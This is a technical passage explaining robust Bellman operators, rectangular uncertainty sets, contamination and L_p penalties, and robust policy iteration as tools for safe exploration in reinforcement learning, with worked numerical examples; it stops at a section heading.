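# Robust Bellman operators and distributionally robust policy iteration for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

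## Background: policy iteration and the risk of exploring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. A robot learning to walk, for example, gains reward for covering distance and loses it for falling. At first the agent does not know what its actions do, so it has to try them, and some will turn out badly. Research on safe exploration aims to limit the harm done while the agent learns.

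One approach is to value each state pessimistically, using the worst of a set of probability distributions that might describe the agent's situation. The robust Bellman operator formalizes this. If the true distribution lies in the set, the result is a lower bound on expected reward, and the bound can tighten as data accumulate and the set shrinks. The classical version takes the worst case over how the environment responds. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) instead takes the worst case over the agent's own choice of actions, and builds a form of policy iteration on that. Both versions modify standard policy iteration, which this section explains first.

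### Values and the Bellman operator

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $r(s,a)$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward $t$ steps away count for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. A policy $\pi$ assigns each action a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ in each state. The value function of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state:

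$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. From a start state, the agent moves to a good state or a bad one, then returns to the start. The good state gives a reward of 1, and the other states give 0. One action reaches the good state with probability $p$, the other with probability $1-p$. If a policy reaches the good state with probability $q$, the value of the start state is $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.8$, this value is 3.79 for the better action and 0.95 for the worse one.

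In larger problems nobody wants to derive such formulas by hand. The Bellman operator of a policy takes any guess $V$ at the values and improves it by one step of lookahead:

$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q_V(s,a),\qquad Q_V(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The operator gives the value of acting once, collecting the reward, then stopping and receiving $V$ at the next state. In the example, if we start with a guess of zero everywhere, the entry for the start state goes 0, 0.72, 0.72, 1.30 over the first four applications and continues to rise towards 3.79.

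Two properties of this operator carry most of the theory. Write $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ for the transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions. The operator is monotone: if $U\le V$ in every state, then

$$(T^\pi V)(s)-(T^\pi U)(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,\big(V(s')-U(s')\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

because probabilities are never negative. It is also a contraction, since for any $U$ and $V$

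$$\big|(T^\pi U)(s)-(T^\pi V)(s)\big|\le\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,\big|U(s')-V(s')\big|\le\gamma\max_{x}|U(x)-V(x)|.$$

Because the operator is a contraction, applying it repeatedly brings any two guesses together, so $V^\pi$ is the only function it leaves unchanged.

Suppose a cautious operator always returns values at or below those of $T^\pi$, and let $U$ be its fixed point. Then $U\le T^\pi U$. Because $T^\pi$ is monotone, applying it repeatedly gives $U\le T^\pi U\le (T^\pi)^2U\le\dots\to V^\pi$. Caution at each step therefore makes $U$ a lower bound on $V^\pi$, the value of the whole future.

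### Policy iteration, exact and sampled

Finding an optimal policy requires a greedy step as well as policy evaluation. Given a value function $V$, the greedy step chooses in each state an action with the highest $Q_V(s,a)$. Value iteration alternates this step with a single application of the Bellman operator, and the distance between its value estimate and the optimal value function shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ each round. Policy iteration evaluates each new policy exactly, by solving a linear system with one equation per state, before taking the next greedy step.

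Modified policy iteration sits between the two. It applies the operator $m$ times and moves on:

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \text{greedy for}\ V_t,\qquad V_{t+1}=(T^{\pi_{t+1}})^m\,V_t .$$

Setting $m=1$ gives value iteration, and letting $m$ go to infinity gives policy iteration.

*Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) proves that for $m>1$ no norm makes the combined update a contraction, even though each $T^\pi$ is one. The counterexample has two states. The agent can stay or switch, and only the second state gives a reward, 1 per step. Suppose one starting guess puts a tiny value $\varepsilon$ on the first state and zero on the second, and another does the reverse. Under the first guess, the greedy policy goes to the first state and stays there; under the second, it goes to the second state and stays there. After $m$ evaluation steps the two value functions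 differ by $(\gamma-\gamma^m)/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 3.1 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $m=5$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The algorithm still converges, but proofs about it, including those for robust versions, cannot rely on the combined update being a contraction.

The updates above assume that the agent knows $P$. A learning agent does not, so it replaces the expectation with samples. From a state $s$, it follows the policy for $m$ steps, sums the discounted rewards and adds its discounted old estimate of the value of the last state: $\sum_{t=0}^{m-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^mV(s_m)$. The expected value of this sum is $(T^\pi)^mV(s)$, but an average over finitely many runs has sampling error. In large problems, fitting a function to the estimates instead of storing one value per state adds a second error. Scherrer and colleagues write the result as $V_{t+1}=(T^{\pi_{t+1}})^mV_t$ plus an evaluation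 error. Smirnova and colleagues set out to guard against the part of this error due to finite samples.

The greedy step makes such errors worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often an overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The larger estimate then averages $+0.5$. With ten such actions, it averages 0.998. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) describes the same effect in deep reinforcement learning, where policy updates selectively exploit small errors in the network that estimates Q-values. By a bound in Grand-Clément's notes, if a value function is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum everywhere, its greedy policy can fall short of the optimum by up to $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

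### Why exploring is risky

An agent that always takes the greedy action never learns which of its low estimates were wrong, so it must sometimes explore by taking an action that looks worse. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes this as giving up reward for knowledge, with the greatest loss at the start, when the agent has learned least and acts almost at random.

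The common exploration rules do little to limit this risk. One takes a uniformly random action with some small probability. Another, Boltzmann exploration, draws actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated value. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that most such rules do not account for risk. Their running example is a helicopter learning to hover, which may crash constantly under random exploration. They also noted the more basic difficulty that, without outside knowledge, the agent has to visit a disastrous state before it can label it as one. Looking one step ahead is not enough either, because an action that is harmless in itself can lead to a state from which even a reliable policy struggles to recover, as Garcelon and colleagues observe.

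Exploration becomes riskier as the number of action dimensions grows. Suppose a robot has $d$ motors, a random command to each is tolerable 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a single bad command spoils the movement. A random action is then acceptable with probability $0.9^d$: 90% for one motor, 53% for six, and 12% for twenty. Real joints are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but Smirnova and colleagues also attribute the brittleness of exploration in high-dimensional spaces to the growing number of low-performing actions. More dimensions also leave less data per action. With ten settings per motor, there are $10^d$ actions to estimate, and each poor estimate is another chance for the greedy step to choose an action that looks good only because of estimation error.

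### What "safe exploration" means

García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning broadly, to include both "reasonable system performance" and respect for safety constraints, during learning, deployment or both. The term is now used for three different aims, and a method that achieves one of them may not help with the others.

In robotics, safe exploration usually means staying within constraints in the real environment. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, take the strict view that every intermediate policy must be safe, as well as the final one. Their agent acts only where some policy can keep all future states within the constraints under every transition the agent still considers possible. It learned classic control tasks without violating the constraints, but it needed at least a rough prior model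 to start.

Other methods allow a small probability of failure. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) consider constraints such as "the chance of a collision during an episode stays below $\delta$", rather than the more usual cap on expected cumulative cost. A policy that spends one step per episode in a forbidden zone has the same undiscounted expected cost as one that spends a hundred steps there in 1% of episodes, but the first policy fails in every episode. Their method bounds the violation during training with high probability. They used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

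A different aim is to keep expected return above a floor. García and Fernández list this among the constrained criteria, for cases where a reasonably good policy already exists and exploration must not take performance below some margin. Garcelon and colleagues made the floor relative to a known baseline policy $\pi_b$. When learning proceeds in episodes from a fixed state $s_0$, they require with high probability that

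$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}V^{\pi_j}(s_0)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}(s_0)\qquad\text{for every } k,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the policy in episode $j$ and $\alpha$ is the share of performance that the user will sacrifice. A floor on the rewards actually received would be stronger, but no algorithm can promise it, because even the optimal policy has unlucky runs.

The cumulative form allows individual episodes to perform far worse than the baseline. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a baseline with an expected return of 100, an algorithm that runs the baseline for nine episodes can run a policy with an expected return of zero in the tenth. The requirement restricts the learning algorithm. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes such conservative exploration from constrained MDPs, which restrict the optimal policy.

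Finally, safe exploration can mean not acting on estimates that the data do not support. Smirnova and colleagues call this "safety under finite sample estimates". Their concern is that an overly optimistic value can lead the agent to a bad choice. A simple safeguard is to count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and keep to a baseline policy wherever the count is low. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) find this safeguard insufficient for physical safety. It guarantees, approximately and with high probability, a policy no worse than a baseline assumed to be safe, but it does not bound the chance of reaching a forbidden state. They add a separate filter that removes actions whose worst-case risk is too high.

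Robust Bellman operators mostly help keep return above a floor and guard against unreliable estimates. They bound a sum of rewards, so a constraint affects them only as far as the reward function penalises violations. For example, a robot whose policy has a high robust value may still break things if the reward function doesn't penalise breakage.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Defining a worst case also requires specifying what is uncertain. Some uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, as with a die that stays unpredictable however often one rolls it. Some comes from limited data and shrinks as the agent collects more. García and Fernández therefore separate the two, calling the first "inherent" and the second "parameter" uncertainty. In machine learning, they are also called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

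The epistemic part of the uncertainty justifies caution early in learning and less of it later. Özalp raises a serious objection to using it this way, arguing that the agent ought to visit the states and actions with high epistemic uncertainty, and that pessimism about them suppresses exploration. Reducing the pessimism as the agent gains experience only partly answers this, because the agent gains little experience of the states and actions it avoids.

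The system may also fail to execute the action the agent chose, for example because an actuator fails or a patient forgets to take a prescribed drug (*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, 2023). *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) models this with a probability $G(\tilde a\mid a)$ that the system executes $\tilde a$ when the command was $a$. If $G$ is known, averaging the transition probabilities over $\tilde a$ gives another ordinary MDP, so the problem is not new in principle. An unknown or hostile disturbance is harder to handle. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) models it in two ways. An adversary either replaces the action with some probability or adds a perturbation to it. The operator of Smirnova and colleagues also alters the agent's actions,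 but its purpose is to account for limited data, not actual interference with the controls.

### A distance between distributions

"Every distribution close to this one" needs a measure of closeness, and the usual choice here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose we estimate from data that a robot's step succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a slip with probability 0.1. A distribution with a 0.2 chance of slipping has divergence $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)\approx0.044$ from this estimate, and a fifty-fifty distribution has divergence 0.51. If the agent allows every distribution within a radius $\epsilon=0.044$, the worst case is roughly a doubled risk of slipping. With a reward of 2 for a good step and $-10$ for a slip, this lowers the expected reward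 from 0.8 to $-0.4$, so the step is no longer worth taking.

The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping the original and fifty-fifty distributions changes it from 0.51 to 0.37. The asymmetry becomes extreme when a probability is zero. If $p$ gives slipping zero probability, any $q$ that allows slipping has infinite divergence from $p$, so no finite radius includes it. Smirnova and colleagues put the worst-case action distribution first and the agent's policy second, so an action to which the policy gives zero probability can never enter the worst case, however bad it is.

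## The robust Bellman operator over transition models

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model $P$ of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of models, and evaluates each policy under its worst-case model in that set. Satia and Lave studied the idea in 1973. In separate 2005 papers, Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui gave it its modern form, and Grand-Clément brings the main results since then into one framework.

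### A minimum over models

The set usually contains every model close to a reference or "nominal" model $\hat P$, such as the transition frequencies in the agent's data. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) uses four measures of closeness: KL divergence, chi-square divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance. Total variation is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the outcomes are.

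Write $T^\pi_P$ for the Bellman operator of policy $\pi$ under model $P$. The robust Bellman operator of $\pi$ takes the lowest result in each state:

$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal P}V)(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big).$$

The optimal robust Bellman operator then picks the policy for which this minimum is highest:

$$(T^*_{\mathcal P}V)(s)=\max_\pi\,(T^\pi_{\mathcal P}V)(s).$$

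Both operators are monotone, because raising $V$ raises the result under every model and so raises the minimum. Both are also contractions. To see this for a fixed policy, take two value functions $V$ and $W$ and a state $s$, and let $P$ be the model that attains the minimum for $W$ in that state. Each ordinary operator $T^\pi_P$ is a contraction, so

$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal P}V)(s)\le(T^\pi_PV)(s)\le(T^\pi_PW)(s)+\gamma\max_x|V(x)-W(x)|=(T^\pi_{\mathcal P}W)(s)+\gamma\max_x|V(x)-W(x)|.$$

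Swapping $V$ and $W$ gives the same bound in the other direction. Applying either operator repeatedly therefore converges to a unique fixed point, which we call $U^\pi$ for the fixed-policy operator and $U^*$ for the optimal operator.

### The fixed point as a lower bound

Suppose the true model $P_0$ lies in the set. A minimum over the set cannot exceed the result for one of its members, so $T^\pi_{\mathcal P}V\le T^\pi_{P_0}V$ for every $V$. The robust operator is therefore cautious at every step, and by the monotonicity argument in the background section its fixed point is a lower bound on the policy's true value:

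$$U^\pi\ \le\ V^\pi_{P_0}.$$

The same holds for $U^*$. A single policy $\pi^*$ attains the maximum in $T^*_{\mathcal P}U^*$ in every state, so $U^*$ is also the fixed point of that policy's robust operator. An agent that computes $U^*$ and then follows $\pi^*$ will therefore get at least $U^*$ in expectation. The proof does not depend on the shape of the set.

Whether the bound is tight depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. An uncertainty set is *s-rectangular* if it is a Cartesian product $\mathcal P=\times_s\mathcal P_s$ with one factor per state, so that any transitions it allows in one state can be combined with any it allows in another. It is *sa-rectangular* if it is a product over state-action pairs, so that the choice of transitions for one action doesn't restrict the choice for another.

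With either kind of rectangularity, take the worst transitions for $U^\pi$ in each state separately and assemble them into one model $P^-$. Rectangularity guarantees that $P^-$ belongs to the set. By construction $T^\pi_{P^-}U^\pi=U^\pi$, so $U^\pi$ is the ordinary value of $\pi$ under a model that the set really contains. Since $U^\pi$ is also below the policy's value under every other model in the set,

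$$U^\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^\pi_P(s)\qquad\text{in every state }s,$$

and one model attains the minimum in all states together.

Grand-Clément explains this result by treating evaluation as an MDP in which an imaginary opponent makes the decisions. In state $s$ the opponent's actions are the transition distributions in $\mathcal P_s$, and its reward is minus the agent's. A policy for the opponent chooses a distribution from $\mathcal P_s$ in each state, which is the same as choosing a model from a rectangular set. The ordinary theory of MDPs then applies, so value iteration or policy iteration will find the worst model.

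The two kinds of rectangularity differ in what the opponent knows. In an sa-rectangular set the opponent in effect sees the agent's action before choosing the transitions, while in an s-rectangular set the opponent has to commit first, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, put it. If the opponent moves last, the agent gains nothing by randomising, and the optimal operator simplifies to

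$$(T^*_{\mathcal P}V)(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big).$$

If the opponent commits first, the best policy may have to mix actions. In the example with a good and a bad state, one action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, mixing the two actions evenly guarantees a value of 2.37, while every deterministic policy has a worst-case value of 0. An sa-rectangular set would let the opponent choose the two actions' probabilities separately and make both lead to the bad state, so no policy could guarantee more than 0.

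### How likely the bound is to hold

An agent that builds its set from data cannot be certain that the set contains the true model. Let $\hat\pi$ be the optimal robust policy for the set, $z$ its robust value from the starting state, and $J(\hat\pi,P_0)$ its true expected return. Whenever the set contains the truth, the lower bound holds, so

$$\Pr\big(J(\hat\pi,P_0)\ge z\big)\ \ge\ \Pr(P_0\in\mathcal P).$$

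If the set contains the true transition model with 95% probability, the bound holds for all policies at once with at least 95% probability. The agent can therefore use the same data to build the set and to choose the policy.

The set has to contain the true transition probabilities for every state-action pair at once, so it is larger than a confidence set for one pair. For example, a robot might have four actions and ten states, of which nine are upright postures that earn 1 per step and the tenth is a permanent fall that earns nothing. To keep the total chance of error below 5%, we can allow 0.125% for each of the 40 pairs. A standard inequality due to Weissman and colleagues (2003) compares the observed frequencies of $S$ outcomes in $n$ samples with their true probabilities. The chance that the absolute differences sum to at least $\beta$ is at most $(2^S-2)e^{-n\beta^2/2}$. With $S=10$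 and 100 samples per pair, setting this bound to 0.125% gives $\beta=0.52$, which allows the opponent to move 26% of the total probability from one outcome to another.

If the robot never fell in the data, its estimated value with $\gamma=0.9$ is 10. In the worst model in the set, it falls from any upright posture 26% of the time, so the guaranteed value is only $1/(1-0.9\times0.74)\approx3.0$. With 100,000 samples per pair, the radius shrinks to 0.0165 and the guaranteed value rises to 9.3. These figures assume a sample size fixed in advance. An agent that rebuilds its set as it learns needs somewhat larger sets, because all of them must contain the true model.

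Some robust MDPs use the uncertainty set to cover differences between a simulator and the real world rather than sampling error. Xu and colleagues centre the set on a simulator and choose a radius that allows for differences in, for example, friction or mass. More simulated data help to locate the centre but do not shrink the set. For total variation sets and tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues prove that roughly $H^5$ times the number of state-action pairs, divided by the square of the permitted error, is enough data to find a nearly optimal robust policy. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 550 million samples. That number is sufficient, but practical problems may need far fewer. The guarantee also differs in kind from one based on sampling error, because the radius is a judgement about the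 simulator that no amount of simulated data can confirm.

### The contamination set

The effect of a worst case is easiest to calculate for the contamination set, which Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, adapted from robust statistics. With probability $1-\rho$ the next state follows the nominal distribution $\hat p$, and with probability $\rho$ it follows any distribution at all:

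$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{(1-\rho)\,\hat p+\rho\,q\ :\ q\text{ any distribution over states}\}.$$

The worst $q$ puts everything on the state with the lowest value, so

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=(1-\rho)\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V(s')+\rho\min_xV(x).$$

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The nominal expectation is 9. If 0 is the lowest value of any state and $\rho=0.1$, the backup uses $0.9\times9+0.1\times0=8.1$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the action's Q-value falls from 9.1 to 8.29.

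When the lowest value is 0, contamination has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by $1-\rho$, so a loss of 10% per step compounds over time. For the robot that never fell in the data, the effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.81, and the value from 10 to $1/(1-0.81)\approx 5.26$.

Wang and Zou note that every distribution in the contamination set lies within total variation distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. The total variation set is therefore at least as conservative, since a minimum over a larger set is never higher, but they conclude that it is less conservative. In the example, total variation lets the opponent move 0.1 of the probability from the good outcome to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the expectation falls to 8.0, compared with 8.1 under contamination.

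The example also shows that a bound can hold without coverage. The contamination set contains the true distribution only if each outcome has at least 90% of its nominal probability. If the bad outcome's true probability is 0.08 instead of 0.1, the true distribution is outside the set, but the true expectation of 9.2 is still above the bound of 8.1. The bound therefore holds with at least the coverage probability.

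Because the contaminated backup is linear in $\hat p$, an agent can estimate it without bias from a single observed next state $s'$. Wang and Zou use this in a robust version of Q-learning, a method that updates a table of Q-values after each step. In terms of rewards, the update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\gamma\rho\min_x\max_{a'}Q(x,a').$$

They prove that the table converges to the optimal robust Q-values at the same rate as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. The same method fails for a KL set because a KL ball around a single observed outcome contains only that outcome, so the update would not be robust at all. For KL sets, a dual formula instead reduces finding the worst case to a search over one number.

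Unlike a KL set around the observed frequencies, the contamination set also covers next states that have never appeared in the data. But these include impossible ones, so a robot in a corridor has to allow for a 10% chance of jumping to the worst place in the building at every step.

### What rectangularity is needed for

Many natural uncertainty sets are not rectangular. If a robot does not know how slippery the floor is, for example, one unknown number affects the transitions in every state. Using such a set exactly causes two problems.

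Just evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on all large problems. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which the states are cities, there is only one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it is in its home city. The opponent picks the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each city must sum to 1, as must those on the roads out. The opponent therefore can't choose each city's probabilities independently, and the average time between visits home is at most the number of cities $n$. The agent starts at home, so its value is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The opponent can reach this bound only by sending the agent on a tour that visits every city once before returning. Computing the worst case would thus settle whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The set of allowed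 probabilities in this proof is convex, so convexity alone doesn't make evaluation easy.

The best policy may also have to remember the past. One example is an undiscounted game with a single coin, whose chance $p$ of landing heads may be anything from 0 to 1. The agent watches two tosses and earns 1 if they differ. It then enters a betting state, where it earns 1 if it calls the third toss correctly. Under a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, the agent calls heads with some fixed probability. If the coin always lands on the side the agent is less likely to call, the first two tosses never differ and the expected return is at most 1/2. If the agent instead bets that the third toss will match the first, it wins the bet with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$ and earns the bonus with probability $2p(1-p)$. These add up to 1 for every $p$, so remembering the first toss doubles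 the guaranteed expected return.

The robust operator cannot find this policy because it minimises separately in each state, as though each toss used a different coin. Its fixed point is 1/2. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the problem as a lack of contractive robust Bellman operators for non-rectangular sets. More precisely, the operator still contracts, but its fixed point is the worst-case value over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. This value is a valid lower bound for the original set, but it may be loose.

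Memory can help the agent even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. In the example with the good and bad states, suppose the opponent must choose either $p=0$ or $p=1$. Only one state has uncertain transitions, so the set is s-rectangular. The agent can try an action once, see where it leads, and act correctly from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$ this guarantees 4.29, against 2.37 for the best stationary policy. If the set is convex, the opponent can choose $p=1/2$, and the agent then learns nothing useful from experience. Grand-Clément proves that closed, convex, s-rectangular sets always have an optimal stationary policy. Sa-rectangular sets have one even when they aren't convex.

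Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed convex set $\mathcal P$, the fixed point of $T^*_{\mathcal P}$ equals the best guaranteed return for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular. Some families of non-rectangular sets remain tractable under extra assumptions about the rewards.

Rectangularity makes the guaranteed return more pessimistic, halving it in the coin game. In the slippery-floor example, a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery exactly where a slip does most harm and dry where a slip would help. This combination becomes less plausible as more states share a common cause, but the robust operator does not account for that. Ho and colleagues point out that s-rectangular sets are often less conservative than sa-rectangular ones, but they still treat the states as unrelated.

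The pessimism does protect against an environment that changes over time. Grand-Clément also considers an opponent who can change the transitions at every step after seeing the current state. Against this opponent, any set gives the same worst case as its s-rectangular extension, and an optimal policy needs no memory. A rectangular lower bound therefore remains valid if the environment keeps changing within the set, as when a robot's battery runs down or its floor gets wet. An agent in a fixed but unknown environment does not need this protection, because the transitions do not change.

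### Robust policy iteration

Robust policy iteration alternates the same two steps as the ordinary algorithm. Given the robust value $U_t$ of the current policy $\pi_t$, it picks a policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that attains the maximum in $T^*_{\mathcal P}U_t$, and then computes that policy's robust value $U_{t+1}$. The guaranteed value never falls from one round to the next, because

$$U_t=T^{\pi_t}_{\mathcal P}U_t\ \le\ T^*_{\mathcal P}U_t=T^{\pi_{t+1}}_{\mathcal P}U_t,$$

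and applying the monotone operator of $\pi_{t+1}$ repeatedly gives $U_t\le U_{t+1}$. For rectangular sets that are closed and convex, the largest gap to $U^*$ shrinks by at least a factor $\gamma$ each round.

The true value may still fall. If one action has a true value of 10 and a worst case of 2, and another has a true value of 5 and a worst case of 4, the algorithm switches to the second. This raises the worst-case value from 2 to 4 but halves the true value.

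Evaluating a policy is much harder than in an ordinary MDP because the worst model depends on the values, so the agent can't solve one linear system. It has to solve the opponent's MDP, usually as a large linear program when linear inequalities describe the set of models. Modified policy iteration suggests reducing the computation by applying the current policy's robust operator only a few times before improving the policy. According to Ho and colleagues, early methods of this kind had doubtful convergence proofs, because alternating a maximum with an approximate minimum can lead to endless cycles. Such a cycle occurs in the example with the good and bad states if the agent and the opponent just take turns responding to each other. The agent picks one action, the opponent makes it lead to the bad state, the agent switches to the other action, the opponent reverses the probabilities, and so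 on.

Kaufman and Schaefer gave the first robust modified policy iteration with a convergence proof in 2013, for sa-rectangular sets. Ho and colleagues extended the approach to s-rectangular sets with a method that only partially evaluates each policy but still converges at rate $\gamma$. They also found fast ways to compute the robust operator when the set limits the sum of absolute changes in probability (the $L_1$ distance). If all changes are weighted equally, the worst distribution can be found by moving probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one until the total change reaches the limit. This requires little more than a sort, whereas the worst-case running time of general linear-programming software grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states. In their experiments, the combined method was many orders of magnitude faster than robust value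 iteration with such software.

Recent papers have studied whether robust policy iteration is *strongly polynomial*, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the size of the problem, regardless of how many digits its numbers have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, proved that it is for sa-rectangular sets that limit the largest change in any single probability, provided the discount factor is fixed. For general sets with linear constraints, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives a version that, at a fixed discount factor, runs in polynomial but not strongly polynomial time, because each evaluation solves a linear program. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*,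 then covered $L_1$ sets and proved hardness results for some other norms, so the problem can be hard even when the set is rectangular. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, improved the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ bounds and extended strongly polynomial results to Wasserstein sets.

### Robustness as a penalty

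For some sets the worst case has a formula so simple that robust evaluation is just ordinary evaluation with a penalty. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, derive it for sets that limit the change in the transition probabilities in any $L_p$ norm. Write a model's next-state distribution as $\hat p+u$. The entries of $u$ sum to zero, since probabilities must still sum to 1, and the $L_p$ norm of $u$ is at most $\beta$. Because of the zero sum, subtracting a constant $\omega$ from every value leaves $\sum_{s'}u(s')V(s')$ unchanged. Hölder's inequality, with $1/p+1/q=1$, then gives

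$$\min_u\sum_{s'}u(s')V(s')=-\beta\,\kappa_q(V),\qquad \kappa_q(V)=\min_\omega\|V-\omega\|_q.$$

The penalty in the backup is therefore $\gamma\beta\kappa_q(V)$, where $\beta$ is the amount of uncertainty and $\kappa_q(V)$ measures how much the values vary between states. For the $L_1$ norm, $\kappa$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. In the contamination example, values of 10 and 0 give $\kappa=5$. A budget of $\beta=0.2$ lets the opponent move 0.1 of the probability, which lowers the expectation from 9 to 8, the same result as for total variation.

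Kumar and colleagues point out that earlier work by Derman and colleagues left out the zero-sum condition, which made the penalty depend on the size of the values rather than their spread. If the two values were 110 and 100 instead of 10 and 0, the correct penalty on the expectation would still be 1, but the earlier formula would give 22.

The formula also relies on the probabilities staying valid under every allowed change. Kumar and colleagues therefore choose small radii and exclude impossible transitions. Excluding a transition is sensible when it is a jump across a grid, but risky when it seems impossible only because it is missing from the data. If we exclude falling because the robot has never fallen, all remaining next states have the same value, so the penalty is zero and the robust value is 10, the same as the ordinary value.

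When the radius differs between actions, the penalty is larger for actions with less data. An agent that optimises robust values tends to avoid these actions, which protects it from unreliable estimates but also keeps it from learning more about them. Reversing the sign of the penalty turns it into an exploration bonus.

For s-rectangular sets, the penalty also depends on the policy. The opponent has one budget $\beta_s$ for all the actions in a state, and Kumar and colleagues show that the penalty becomes $\gamma\beta_s\kappa_q(V)\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_q$. The last factor is 1 for a deterministic policy and smaller for one that spreads its probability. With an $L_1$ budget, it equals the probability of the most likely action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 4, and the penalty for a deterministic policy is 3. Always taking the best action gives a robust value of $10-3=7$.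 Mixing the best two evenly gives $9.5-1.5=8$, and mixing all three evenly gives $7.67-1=6.67$. The agent does best by randomising between the two good actions and never taking the poor one. Entropy regularisation, a common reward for randomness in the policy, would instead always leave some probability on every action.

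## The worst case over the agent's own actions

The robust operators described so far keep the policy fixed and vary the environment. In the June 2019 version of their paper, Smirnova and colleagues instead use a single transition model and take the worst case over action distributions close to the agent's policy.

An agent knows its own policy, but if it estimates a state's value by sampling actions from that policy, it may by luck draw too many good ones and overestimate the value. For example, a state might have two actions with Q-values of 10 and 0, which the policy chooses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the state is worth 9. Ten draws miss the bad action 35% of the time, and the average is then 10. The agent can correct for such luck by assuming that the bad action comes up more often than its policy prescribes.

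### Two definitions

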